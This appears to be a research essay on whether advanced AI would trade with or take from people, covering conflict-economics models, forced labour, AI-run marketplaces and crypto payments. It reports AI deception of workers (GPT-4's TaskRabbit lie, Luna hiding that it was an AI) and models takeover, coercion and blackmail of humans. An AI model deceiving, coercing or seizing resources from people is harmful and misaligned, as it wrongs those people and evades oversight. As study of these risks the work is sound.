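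*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AIs would run but people would own. In response to the fear of gradual disempowerment, it argues that the income from automation has to go to someone, and that how to share it is a political problem. A human owner would also have a reason to stop an AI from spending the company's money on its own goals, but would first have to notice the spending, which the boards Critch describes fail to do.

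Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property so that they would have something to lose by fighting. The more the AIs owned, the more they could lose in a war, but people would own a smaller share of the economy and have less power to change the arrangement later.

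## When taking pays more than buying: the formal models

An AI that owns property has something to lose in a fight, but its choice also depends on how much it could win and how likely it is to succeed. One inequality brings these together. Suppose an agent can go on trading, which is worth V to it, or try to take what it wants. The attempt uses up effort and equipment worth C, whether or not it works. With probability q it succeeds, and the agent gets a prize worth R. If it fails, people punish or disable the agent, which costs it a further L. The agent does better by attacking if

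qR − C − (1 − q)L > V

An agent can expect to gain more by taking than by trading if its chance of success is above (V + C + L)/(R + L). Here V is the value of trading, R is the value of the prize, C is the value of the resources used in the attempt, and L is the further loss if it fails. Suppose V is 200, C is 50 and L is 400. The agent needs a chance of success above about 46% if the prize is worth 1,000, and above about 6% if it is worth 10,000.

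Bigger penalties raise this threshold. With the prize of 10,000, increasing the loss from 400 to 40,000 would raise the required chance of victory from 6% to 80%. But a penalty that large would work only on an agent with that much to lose. The agent would never attack if the prize were worth less than V + C, or 250 in this example, because even certain victory would bring it less than trade.

If all four amounts grew tenfold, the threshold would stay the same. Growing abilities therefore make force more attractive to an AI only if the prize grows faster than the value of trade and the losses from fighting. In Armstrong's example of hamburgers and cat videos, the prize grows faster. Barnett expects trade with people to become much more valuable too.

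### How spending on weapons changes the odds

The inequality treats the chance of success as fixed, but both sides can change it by spending on weapons, guards or computer security. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) review the economic models of this spending in *Economics of Conflict*. The models start with a formula that turns each side's weapons into a chance of winning. If the two sides have weapons G₁ and G₂, the most common formula gives the first side a chance of

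G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

The number m measures how decisive an advantage in weapons is. A side with three times the other's weapons wins 75% of the time when m is 1 and 90% when m is 2. Another formula uses the difference between the two sides' weapons instead of the ratio. The economists Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim add a weight for the defender's advantage to the ratio formula. For example, when m is 1, an attacker that would win only 20% of the time with equal weapons needs four times the defender's weapons for an even chance.

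Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these formulas, even for wars between people. The models can therefore show how the chance of success responds to spending, but not what that chance would be for an AI.

They do show that weapons can use up much of what the two sides want. Suppose two equal sides compete for a prize of 100 and m is 1. Each does best by spending 25 on weapons. Each still has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 50 minus the 25 it spent, or 25. Both would be better off sharing the prize unarmed, but then either could take nearly all of it with a few weapons.

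In a fuller model, each side divides its resources between making weapons and making goods, and the winner gets all the goods. Suppose one side starts with 120 units of resources and the other with 80. When m is 1 and both are equally productive, each spends 50 on weapons and can expect goods worth 50. The poorer side spends a larger share of its resources on weapons and catches up completely. The economist Jack Hirshleifer named this result in *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) and found that the richer side pulls ahead only when fighting is decisive enough.

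Being better at useful work can even be a disadvantage. Suppose both sides have 100 units, but the first makes four times as many goods from each unit. It gives up four times as many goods for each unit it puts into weapons, so it puts in only 42 units while the other puts in 83. It then wins only a third of the time. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, kings, lords and knights, who specialised in violence, were richer than the people who produced things.

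Neither result is very reassuring for people facing a superintelligence. The first requires the two sides' resources to be fairly close, and when m is 1 the poorer side must have more than a third as much as the richer. If the poorer side had 10 units and the richer had 1,000, the poorer side would do best to spend everything on weapons. The richer side would spend about 90 units and win about 90% of the time. The second result assumes that the more productive side is no better than its rival at making weapons, but a superintelligence would probably be better at both production and weapons.

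Both sides spend less on weapons if they expect to settle. Suppose each starts with 100 units, m is 1, and a war would destroy half of all the goods. If they expect to fight, each spends 50 on weapons and expects to end up with goods worth 25. If they expect to settle and share equally what they save by not fighting, each spends only 33 on weapons and keeps goods worth 67. Both still arm, because weapons improve their bargaining position. Peaceful exchange between people and AIs could therefore continue for years while both spent heavily on weapons.

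### Why bargaining can fail

In the earlier example of a pot worth 100, war used up resources on both sides, so some settlement was better for both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments fight anyway. His two main answers are that they may hide what they know about their own strength, and that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

Two sides with the same information should agree on the odds of victory. But each side knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to hide or exaggerate them. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how strong the Japanese army was. Telling the Russians would not have convinced them, because a weak Japan would have made the same claims. Explaining the battle plan might have, but would also have made the plan less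 likely to work.

An AI that planned to win by exploiting a security hole would have the same difficulty. If it proved that the hole existed, people would close it, but if it only claimed to have found one, they might think it was bluffing. People who had a hidden way to shut the AI down would also find it hard to prove this without helping the AI disable it.

Even two sides that agree on the odds of winning a fight may be unable to trust each other. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Salib and Goldstein rely on repeated deals to keep the peace, but their two sides gain something from each other every time they trade, whereas a gunslinger gains nothing from having the other alive.

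This mistrust is worse when attacking first gives an advantage. Suppose people and an AI bargain over a pot worth 100, and a war would cost each side 10. The AI has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first but only 40% if people do. The AI can expect 60 from a surprise attack, so it will not keep a deal that gives it less. People can expect 50 from a surprise attack, so they will not keep a deal that gives the AI more than 50, and no division satisfies both sides. If a war cost each side 20, any deal that gave the AI between 50 and 60 would hold.

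Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war by themselves. He thinks they usually make other disputes harder to settle. The advantage might be larger with software than with armies if an AI could copy itself widely in a few minutes or people could switch off every copy at once, although nobody has shown that either is possible.

Fear of a worse bargain later can also lead a side that is losing power to attack, as in the commitment problem that Mohseni describes. Suppose people and an AI divide a pot of 100 every year, and people value each year at 90% of the year before. A war would cost people 100 once, and the winner would get the whole pot every year afterwards. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on.

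If people fight now, they can expect 90 a year, worth 900 in total, or 800 after losses from the war. If they wait, the AI will be strong enough next year to leave them only 10 a year. Even if it gives them this year's whole pot, waiting is worth only 190. People would therefore attack now, even though the AI might never have attacked them. Fearon writes of governments that the declining side "fears the peace it will have to accept". *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to governments that expect a rival to develop superintelligence first.

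The growing side could prevent such a war by giving up some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI might accept limits on its computers for the same reason, but only if people could check that it was keeping to them.

Some goods also make their buyer stronger, which makes selling them risky. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. A war followed. An AI that wanted to buy a large data centre would raise the same worry, because it could use the extra computing power to demand better terms next time. Fearon found that this problem causes war only if even the smallest concession would sharply change the balance of power. Compute is easy to sell in small amounts, so people could stop selling before the balance moved too far, as long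 as they noticed in time.

He also considered disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but he thought the parties could usually compensate the loser or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, and Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really problems of trusting the other side to keep an agreement. An off switch is a possible example. People and an AI could not split the power to use it, and whoever lost the draw would have reason to break the agreement.

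All of this assumes that neither side likes gambling. A government that would rather take a 50% chance of getting everything than get half for certain might refuse every offer. Fearon thinks few leaders are like this, because a leader who kept taking such gambles would lose power. An AI has not gone through this kind of selection, so training might produce one that valued the largest prizes far more than moderate ones.

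### Four ways to restrain a superintelligence

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a revised version of the paper that considered slavery and bribes, models an AI that wants paperclips and gives no weight to people's welfare. It needs zinc to make them, and people own the zinc. He begins with an AI that people can punish and then removes their protections one at a time:

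| Situation | What restrains the AI | Result if the restraint works | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI | Fines, or cuts to its power and compute | It buys zinc | It steals zinc |
| Several AIs are too strong to punish | People can move to a rival | It takes a limited share | It takes everything, and people leave |
| One AI rules alone | People produce less after losing everything | It taxes people | It takes everything, then the little they still produce |
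| An AI has only one chance to take | People produce little until it pays them | It pays in advance | It ignores people |

Only punishment and payment in advance lead to trade. With rival AIs or a single ruler, the AI at best steals less than it could.

#### Punishment

The AI first chooses whether to buy or steal the zinc, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. Unpunished theft would be worth more to the AI than trade, so it buys only if it expects punishment. People punish a theft only if it hurts them more than punishing it would. Suppose a theft does 100 of damage. People will punish it if recovering the zinc and fining the AI costs 60, but not if that costs 150, in which case the AI steals.

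An AI could exploit this by stealing amounts too small to be worth pursuing. Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. But he treats each theft separately in his example, and people might punish even a small one at a loss if they expected that to deter many more.

#### Rival AIs

No government can punish the AIs in the second model, but each AI controls only its own area. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to the area of a rival that takes less. The local AI can avoid this by "skimming", or taking only part of the zinc.

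Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything, T what it gets each period by skimming, and s what it gets each period after people have left. Let δ again be its discount factor, this time from one period to the next. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S now and s in every later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, and therefore

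δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Suppose an AI that takes everything gets 100 at once and 10 a period after people leave, while an AI that skims gets 30 every period. The AI will skim if its discount factor is at least 70/90, or about 0.78.

This protects people only if they can take their work with them and the rivals don't agree to divide them up. A programmer could switch to serving a different AI more easily than a miner could, because the miner would have to leave the mine behind. At least one rival must also treat new arrivals better, perhaps because it needs less zinc.

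#### A single ruler

In the third model, people cannot leave, but they have little reason to produce zinc that the AI will take. Thompson says that a single ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what people produce, because a fall in their output reduces what it can take later. The ruler may therefore tax people and leave them enough to make it worthwhile to produce more. The formula is the same, but T is now the tax and s is what the ruler gets after people have cut production. With the same numbers, the ruler taxes people if its discount factor is at least 0.78.

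In both models, Thompson assumes that trade brings the AI less than any kind of theft, including the 10 a period it could still take after people had fled or cut production. The result that a strong AI never trades follows from this assumption. But people may work harder for a buyer than for a thief. If trade brought the AI 40 a period, it would gain more by trading than by skimming or taxing, and an AI with a discount factor above 0.67 would also choose trade over taking everything.

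Thompson suggests that a ruler might also gain by limiting its own power. Suppose people who fear arbitrary seizures produce 60 units, of which the AI takes 30. If it promised never to take more than a third, they might produce 120, and it would get 40. The AI would struggle to make people believe the promise, since an AI strong enough to rule alone could break it at any time.

#### Payment in advance

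The AI in the fourth model has only one opportunity to take zinc, so it has no reason to think about later harvests. People know that it will steal any large stock they produce, so they produce only enough zinc for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays first.

The AI can accept the offer and pay now for zinc to be delivered later, or it can ignore people and look for resources elsewhere. Suppose the zinc will be worth 40 to it on delivery, while ignoring people is worth 30 now. It will pay in advance if one unit of value at delivery is worth at least 0.75 to it today. People deliver the zinc because the AI would seize what little they had if they didn't.

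This works only if people can keep the payment. In Thompson's model, the AI takes something back only when people break their promise. But an AI strong enough to do that could also collect the zinc and then take back its payment. People would be safer accepting a meal or a medical treatment than money or a machine, because the AI can't easily take back a meal they have eaten.

People can withhold only what they have not yet produced. An AI could take existing mines and power stations, and zinc still in the ground, and use them without anyone's help. A person who refused to work would still need some protection against threats. Payment in advance may therefore be a reasonable defence for skilled work but a poor one for land.

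Thompson writes that people do worse in each successive model. But when the AI pays them in advance, they get the best result possible in the AI model, whereas a ruler only taxes them. They do better because Thompson assumes they can choose how much to produce before the AI acts, which they can't do under a single ruler. If people could organise in the same way under a ruler, the ruler might pay them too.

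### Whether patience protects people

A digital mind has no natural lifespan, so Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient. He concludes that it would take everything only if it were impatient and people could neither punish nor escape it. If patience protects people, they may be fairly safe even from an AI that no one can stop.

But his models with rival AIs and a single ruler give the AI no way to replace what people produce. The following numbers are an added illustration and do not come from his paper. Suppose the ruler can spend 200 once on machines that use the land and energy people now use, and that bring it 50 a period, starting immediately. It can't have both the machines and the tax. Replacing people is then worth 50/(1 − δ) − 200, while taxing them is worth 30/(1 − δ). Replacement is better if

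20/(1 − δ) > 200

which is true whenever δ is above 0.9. The total value of each choice depends on the ruler's patience:

| Discount factor | Take everything now | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 60 | −100 |
| 0.85 | 157 | 200 | 133 |
| 0.95 | 290 | 600 | 800 |

An impatient ruler takes everything, a moderately patient one taxes people, and a very patient one replaces them. People are safe only if the ruler's discount factor, which rises with patience, is between 0.78 and 0.9. If the ruler also seized people's existing stock, worth 100, when it replaced them, it would replace them at any discount factor above 0.8, so people would be safe only between 0.78 and 0.8.

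A higher price for the machines would delay replacement. If they cost 2,000 instead of 200, the ruler would need a discount factor above 0.99 to replace people. But as long as the machines bring in more than the tax, a sufficiently patient ruler would buy them at any finite price. If they brought in less than the tax of 30 a period, the ruler would never replace people, however patient it was, because people would produce more for it than the machines. Thompson expects people to remain useful because of comparative advantage, but as the earlier example of the machine parts showed, their work might still not cover their upkeep.

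Patience can also encourage war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a model in which two equal sides compete for the same resource in two periods. They can share it each time, or fight in the first period and eliminate the loser. Fighting destroys part of the resource in both periods, but the winner no longer has to share or spend anything on weapons.

When m is 1 and both sides value the second period as much as the first, they prefer war if it would destroy less than 20% of the resource. If they value the second period only half as much, they prefer war only if it would destroy less than about 14%. More patient sides accept a more destructive war because they care more about the years without a rival. Neither side in this model produces anything for the other, so the model is closest to a future in which an AI has no use for people's work.

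Whether people fight also depends on their patience. In the example of the AI whose chance of winning was about to rise to 80%, people who valued next year at 90% of this year would fight at once. If they valued it at only 50%, fighting now would be worth 80 to them, so they would do better to accept this year's whole pot of 100, even if the AI took everything from next year on.

How a patient AI would treat people depends on what it expects to gain from them. Patience helps when both sides expect to gain more from each other later, as in Salib and Goldstein's repeated deals, but it makes an AI more dangerous when the AI expects to do better without people.

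### Bandits, traders and colonists

Thompson takes the idea of a self-restrained ruler from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared two kinds of bandit. A bandit who raids villages and moves on takes everything he can carry, while one who settles down and drives off his rivals takes a regular share, because he also wants a share of next year's harvest. Viking raiders roughly fit the first description, and feudal lords who collected tribute from the same serfs every year roughly fit the second.

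The comparison helps explain why even brutal rulers usually left peasants enough to live on and plant again. But those rulers had no machines to replace the peasants, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of an AI that has such machines.

The model of payment in advance comes from the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Producers there had no government to protect them from stronger traders who could rob them. They kept few goods worth stealing, which gave the traders a reason to hand over their own goods first and wait for the producers to supply something in return. This allowed the producers to trade even though they could not punish theft.

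This is better evidence for Thompson's fourth model than an invented payoff, since it shows that the arrangement can work without a court or an equal balance of power. But the traders wanted things they could not easily produce themselves. The region had also been a major source of captives for the Atlantic slave trade, and keeping few goods in store does not protect people whom a stronger group wants to seize.

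The European colonisation of the Americas is harder to reconcile with the view that strong parties prefer to trade. Europeans had manufactured goods that the inhabitants wanted, and sometimes exchanged small quantities of them for large areas of land, but they also took a great deal of land by force. They often wanted the land more than anything its inhabitants could produce on it, so killing or expelling the inhabitants left most of what the Europeans wanted intact.

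The comparison between colonists and AIs has limits. Colonists and native peoples often shared no language and had different ideas of what a land sale meant, while an AI could explain a contract in any language. European governments also struggled to control their settlers, so some of the violence was not government policy. Still, the colonists' wealth and productivity did not stop them from conquering people they could have kept trading with.

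Governments have also bought territory from each other. Fearon uses the US purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia to show that money can settle disputes over land. But the threat of force could influence even a sale. Threats of war in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell Louisiana. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war, but the two countries fought anyway.

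France sold the United States its claim to Louisiana, but the native peoples, who were most of the territory's inhabitants, were not parties to the deal and later lost most of their land. AIs might likewise respect property and trade peacefully among themselves while taking what belongs to humans.

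## Whether AI agents need to pay people for their labour

Labour can't be seized the way land can. Settlers could farm the land they took without the help of its former inhabitants, but work requires the worker's cooperation, and a worker can do the job slowly, badly or not at all.

An agent that doesn't want to pay people can threaten them until they work, mislead them, or persuade them to help for nothing. Volunteers can leave at any time, so persuasion is a poor way to staff a power station. Lying takes little effort and may be enough for a ten-minute job, but people who work for months will notice that they aren't being paid. Threats can work for longer, though the agent has to keep them believable.

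### The economics of forced labour

Employers have often found forced labour worth the trouble. According to *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011), force or the threat of it was central to most labour transactions throughout much of history. An AI agent's need for human workers would therefore not be enough to make it pay them.

In their model, an employer can spend money on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusing the job worse for the worker. Suppose a man could earn $100 a day elsewhere, and would want another $20 to put up with this job. An employer who can't threaten him has to pay $120. If the employer can threaten him with harm he would pay $70 a day to avoid, refusing is worth only $30 to him, and he will accept $50. The employer gains from the threat if it costs less than $70 a day to maintain.

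The worker also chooses how hard to try. Suppose the employer pays him only when the work succeeds, and a threat that costs $30 a day to maintain lets the employer cut that payment by $50. If the worker tries hard and succeeds on 90% of days, the threat saves $45 a day on average, which is more than it costs. If he succeeds on only 40% of days, it saves $20, which is less than it costs. A threat is therefore worth more to the employer when the worker tries harder, and coerced workers in the model do work harder. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion always reduces the combined welfare of employers and workers, but that gives an agent no reason to avoid coercion if it places no weight on the workers' welfare.

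They also find that employers coerce workers less when the workers have better alternatives. Such workers demand a larger payment for success, which makes effort more expensive. The employer settles for less effort, so threatening the worker saves less. Chris Blattman (2010), who studied with Bernd Beber why some rebel groups recruit children, gives a more direct reason. He expects tricks and threats to work only on less able people, because able people know they have good options elsewhere and run away if a group coerces them.

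Threats become more effective when workers have worse alternatives, which is worrying for a future in which AI does most jobs. Suppose an agent still needs someone to repair the cooling pipes in its data centre. If other employers have stopped hiring, that person has no better job to leave for. A shortage of workers could increase or reduce coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that it increases coercion only if it raises the price of what the workers make by more than it improves their alternatives.

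### Skilled work and work that is hard to check

A guard can see whether a ditch is getting longer. It is much harder to see whether a technician has left a cable slightly loose, so that a server fails next month. This table uses invented daily figures in dollars to compare the two jobs:

| | Ditch, paid | Ditch, forced | Servers, paid | Servers, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the work | 200 | 180 | 600 | 400 |
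| Wages, or food and guards | 120 | 60 | 300 | 60 |
| Checking the work | 5 | 5 | 20 | 150 |
| Left for the agent | 75 | 115 | 280 | 190 |

The agent does better if it forces people to dig the ditch and pays a technician to repair the servers. The technician's wages are high, but an unwilling technician would do worse work and need far more checking.

The advantage of paying workers depends on how much it costs to check their work. If the agent could test forced repairs for $50 a day instead of $150, forced labour would leave it $290, slightly more than paid labour would. An AI that was very good at inspecting work could therefore profit from forcing people to do jobs that human masters had to pay for.

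Some jobs also require a worker to learn things that are useful to only one employer, such as the quirks of a particular data centre. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion is less workable in such industries. A worker who expects the employer to keep all the benefit has little reason to learn these things.

A more basic difficulty for now is that agents have no bodies. An agent that wanted guards to force people to work would have to pay, deceive or threaten the guards. It could instead blackmail someone by message, but it could not physically stop the victim from going to the police. Such threats suit a single act, such as handing over a password, better than years of skilled work. An agent with machines that could watch and punish everyone would face neither problem.

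### The TaskRabbit test

In the best-known case of an AI deceiving a worker, GPT-4 lied about its eyesight to get someone on TaskRabbit to help it with a puzzle. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on the model explains that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, was testing whether early versions of GPT-4 could gather resources and copy themselves without human help.

The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and make up an excuse instead. It gave one, and the worker sent the answer.

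GPT-4's lie to the worker was about who wanted the work and why, not about the fee. People who hire for bad purposes often lie in the same way, because an honest description would put workers off. But the testers had given GPT-4 the task, and it had no money of its own to save. They also found these early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own. The test is good evidence that a model could lie to a worker when the truth might have ended the job, but it doesn't show whether a model would cheat a worker to avoid paying.

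### A marketplace where agents can hire people

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* suggested it was a gimmick, but described tasks that people could do. One poster offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid them to hold it. Another offered $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". A third wanted someone to collect a registered package from a post office.

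An agent reaches the site through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. It can search for people by skill, location and hourly rate, or post a task and wait for applications. The site holds the fee in escrow until the task is complete, then pays the worker, usually in a stablecoin.

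Far more people signed up for work on RentAHuman than there were agents to hire them. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the site's own early figures of over 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand people for each agent. Few of those people had connected the wallets they needed to get paid. The site later advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Signing up takes very little effort, so these totals are a better measure of how many people were curious than of how many found work.

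*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines all 303 task postings that were public on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and over a third of the postings offered less than $10. A single posting could ask for hundreds of workers, and together the postings advertised 12,049 places. The paper gives inconsistent totals for filled places, but all of them are less than 3% of the advertised places.

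One of the two researchers also tried to earn something by applying for a task that involved following an Instagram page. The researcher followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar call this "engage-then-ghost". The poster gets the work as part of the application, before owing any payment. They also noticed that 35 of the 37 postings marked as completed had no filled places.

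If this happens often, some posters are getting labour by deception on a site built for paying people. But one unpaid task can't show how often it happens, and a new site with too many applicants would have many unfilled places even without deception. It is also unclear whether an AI posted the Instagram task. The method would suit an agent well, however, because few people would go to court over a dollar and escrow protects workers only after the poster has accepted them.

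### Who chose the tasks

A task posted by software may still be a person's idea. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 postings came through the API or MCP. A person can write a short program that posts tasks through either one, and an agent can use the ordinary website through a browser. The site's labels don't help distinguish agents from people, because they described the poster as human for 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came through software.

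One account posted 20 tasks a median of 28 seconds apart, which is too fast for someone typing. This suggests that software posted them, but the software could have been working through a list that its owner wrote.

Several postings show how hard it is to tell whether an agent itself decided to hire people. Seven asked people to telephone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers to an address where a program would collect them. Someone had probably built this system to check facts, and the program just passed the questions on. Another seven came from an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant handing out parts of a software project. Mehta and Deshkumar think its user may not have known about the postings. If so, the agent itself chose to hire people, but to finish its user's work.

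The posting that sounds most like an agent acting on its own wish offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." A person may have written it as a joke, or an agent may have written it, possibly because its owner told it to play that part. None of the 303 postings shows an agent hiring someone for a goal that its owner didn't share.

By the end of May, people seem to have been doing most of the hiring. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that asked someone to do a task. The sites labelled the poster as human in 676 of these and as an agent or bot in 72. Those 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and the labels may be no more reliable than they were in February. Two competing sites had almost no listings, and when YeckehZaare looked again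 in August, one had no open tasks and the other had four.

Three quarters of the listings labelled as coming from agents or bots required action in the physical world, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare treats this difference as a hypothesis, because few accounts were involved and he chose the comparison after seeing the data. The difference would make sense if agents mostly hire people for what software can't do. It also fits the earlier point about checking, since an employer that can't visit the site has to ask for photographs.

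### AI managers with human staff

AI agents have also hired people for ordinary jobs. In early 2026 the start-up Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a company card and a shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna advertised jobs on the website Indeed and held about 20 video interviews with its camera off. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, and that Andon Labs' AI-run café hired a barista in a similar way.

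SFist (2026) reported that Luna did not tell applicants at the start that their only boss would be an AI. When one applicant mentioned the missing picture, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's own account, adds that Luna did not say it was an AI when it judged that doing so would make people less likely to take the job. This was milder than inventing a disability, as GPT-4 did, but the reason was much the same.

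Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their wages, so Luna could not have chosen to cheat them. Luna told Sherwood News that it also had to refer major decisions to people at the company. The shop is therefore useful evidence about whether an agent can recruit and supervise people, but not about whether it would pay them if it could avoid it.

Luna was a lenient supervisor. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. The staff handbook Luna had written called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but the handbook "disappeared" from the agent's memory, according to Andon Labs' account in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna kept excusing the worker until someone at the company told it to look for its old policies.

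*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) broke the news that the AI agent Luna had recommended dismissing a worker. *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, an account of that article in the Russian magazine Profile, describes the steps. Luna first recommended a formal warning. A manager at Andon Labs replied that staff had already spoken to the worker several times, and asked Luna to consider whether this was really the right place for him. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted that the manager's question was leading.

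The company believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired anyone, but the firing is better evidence of how badly Luna kept track of its staff. In July, running on a newer model, the agent recorded "no issue" when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late. An agent this poor at noticing absences could hardly manage people who were trying to escape. This weakness may not last, however. Petersson said developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless and to stick to their goals.

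Felix Carson, who works in the shop, called having an AI boss disgusting. He said he was there because he needed a job, and no one had threatened him. His case illustrates why a person's other options matter to an agent that hires as well as to one that coerces, since someone with few alternatives will accept work he dislikes.

### What agents still need people for

Petersson expects AIs to be "bottlenecked by physical labour" (NDTV, *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*). In his own shop, for example, Luna could choose the candles and set their prices, but a person had to unpack them, clean the floor and open the door. On RentAHuman, 378 of the 779 tasks that YeckehZaare studied (48.5%) required someone to act in the physical world.

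The other main need of AI agents is a legal person to act for them. Andon Labs signed the lease on Luna's shop and helped with the permits. At the company's café in Stockholm, many suppliers asked the AI manager, Mona, for BankID, a Swedish digital identity that it could not have. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Mona signed a three-year, fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall, instead of looking for the cheapest offer, because Vattenfall didn't ask for BankID. Mona could still buy electricity without legal standing, but it had fewer sellers to choose from.

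Agents may not have to pay much for a person's legal identity. Some postings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, all sent through software, offered $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to people who would open accounts on financial platforms and pass the identity checks. Another offered $150 for a verified account. Whoever is behind such a posting gets to use someone else's name, and the platform believes it is dealing with that person.

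Coercion is an unreliable way to get a signature. Courts generally set aside contracts signed under threat, and the signer can go to the police as soon as the threat ends. An agent that needs a three-year lease does better with a willing partner, or with one who doesn't know what they are fronting for. Giving agents the right to make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would remove much of the need for people to sign on their behalf, and much of the income people might earn by doing so.

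Better robots would reduce an agent's need for people to do physical work, but not its need for people to sign documents. The cost of using a robot would limit what an agent would pay a person. Suppose a robot costs $12 an hour to own, repair and supervise, but takes twice as long as a person to stock a shelf. The robot would cost $24 to do what a person does in an hour, so an agent would pay a person up to $24 an hour. If the robot became as fast as the person, that limit would fall to $12, which might be less than the person needs to live on.

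Jobs would probably not all change at once, because a warehouse with level floors and identical boxes is easier for a robot to work in than a flooded basement. People might still earn good wages for awkward repairs long after they had stopped stocking shelves, although those who lost the easier jobs would compete for the harder ones.

Robots would also change an agent's incentive to use forced labour. An agent would have no reason to threaten people into doing work that a machine could do for less than it cost to feed and guard them. But a robot that can't repair a pump may still be able to stand at a door and stop someone from leaving. If robots learned to guard people before they learned to do skilled repairs, an agent could coerce the people it still needed without having to persuade other people to guard them.

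## Whether an AI agent can hold money and spend it

An AI agent that prefers trade to force needs money it can spend. Banks open accounts for people and companies, but the law treats an AI system as someone's property, not as a person or company. A program can, however, spend cryptocurrency without a bank account or a legal identity.

### Why cryptocurrency suits software

A cryptocurrency is a record of balances that many computers keep jointly on a shared ledger, the blockchain. Each balance sits at an address, and each address has a matching secret key, which is a very long number. Software that holds such keys is called a wallet. To pay someone, the holder uses the key to sign a message such as "move $5 from this address to that one". The computers check the signature mathematically and update the balances. They don't check who or what signed, so a program with the key can spend as easily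 as a person.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that Bitcoin let software do business on its own account, without going through a bank and without a person or company behind its finances.

Bitcoin's price moves a great deal. An agent that saves $300 in Bitcoin for next month's server bill may have only $250 worth when the bill arrives. Most agent payments therefore use stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value. The most common is USDC, whose issuer promises to exchange each token for a dollar.

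Stablecoins also make very small payments practical. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) points out that the card fee on a 3-cent purchase can be more than 3 cents. Sending 3 cents in USDC costs less than a cent on Base, a blockchain run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

An agent that can spend from a wallet may not have the wallet's key. Companies that provide wallets for agents often keep the keys, so the agent has to ask the company to sign transactions, and the company can refuse. An agent that has the key can spend without anyone's permission, but so can anyone else who has a copy.

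### One payment, step by step

In 1997 the designers of the web's basic rules reserved an error code, 402, for pages that require payment. Hardly anyone used it until May 2025, when Coinbase built a payment system around it and called it x402. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the whole exchange. Suppose the chess robot wants a computer analysis of a difficult position, which a website sells for 2 cents:

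1. The robot sends the website an ordinary request for the analysis.
2. The website's server replies with code 402, the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The robot's wallet signs an authorisation to move 2 cents of USDC to that address.
4. The robot repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, usually a separate company, which checks that it is valid. If it is, the server runs the analysis.
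6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain. The robot's balance falls by 2 cents and the seller's rises by 2 cents.
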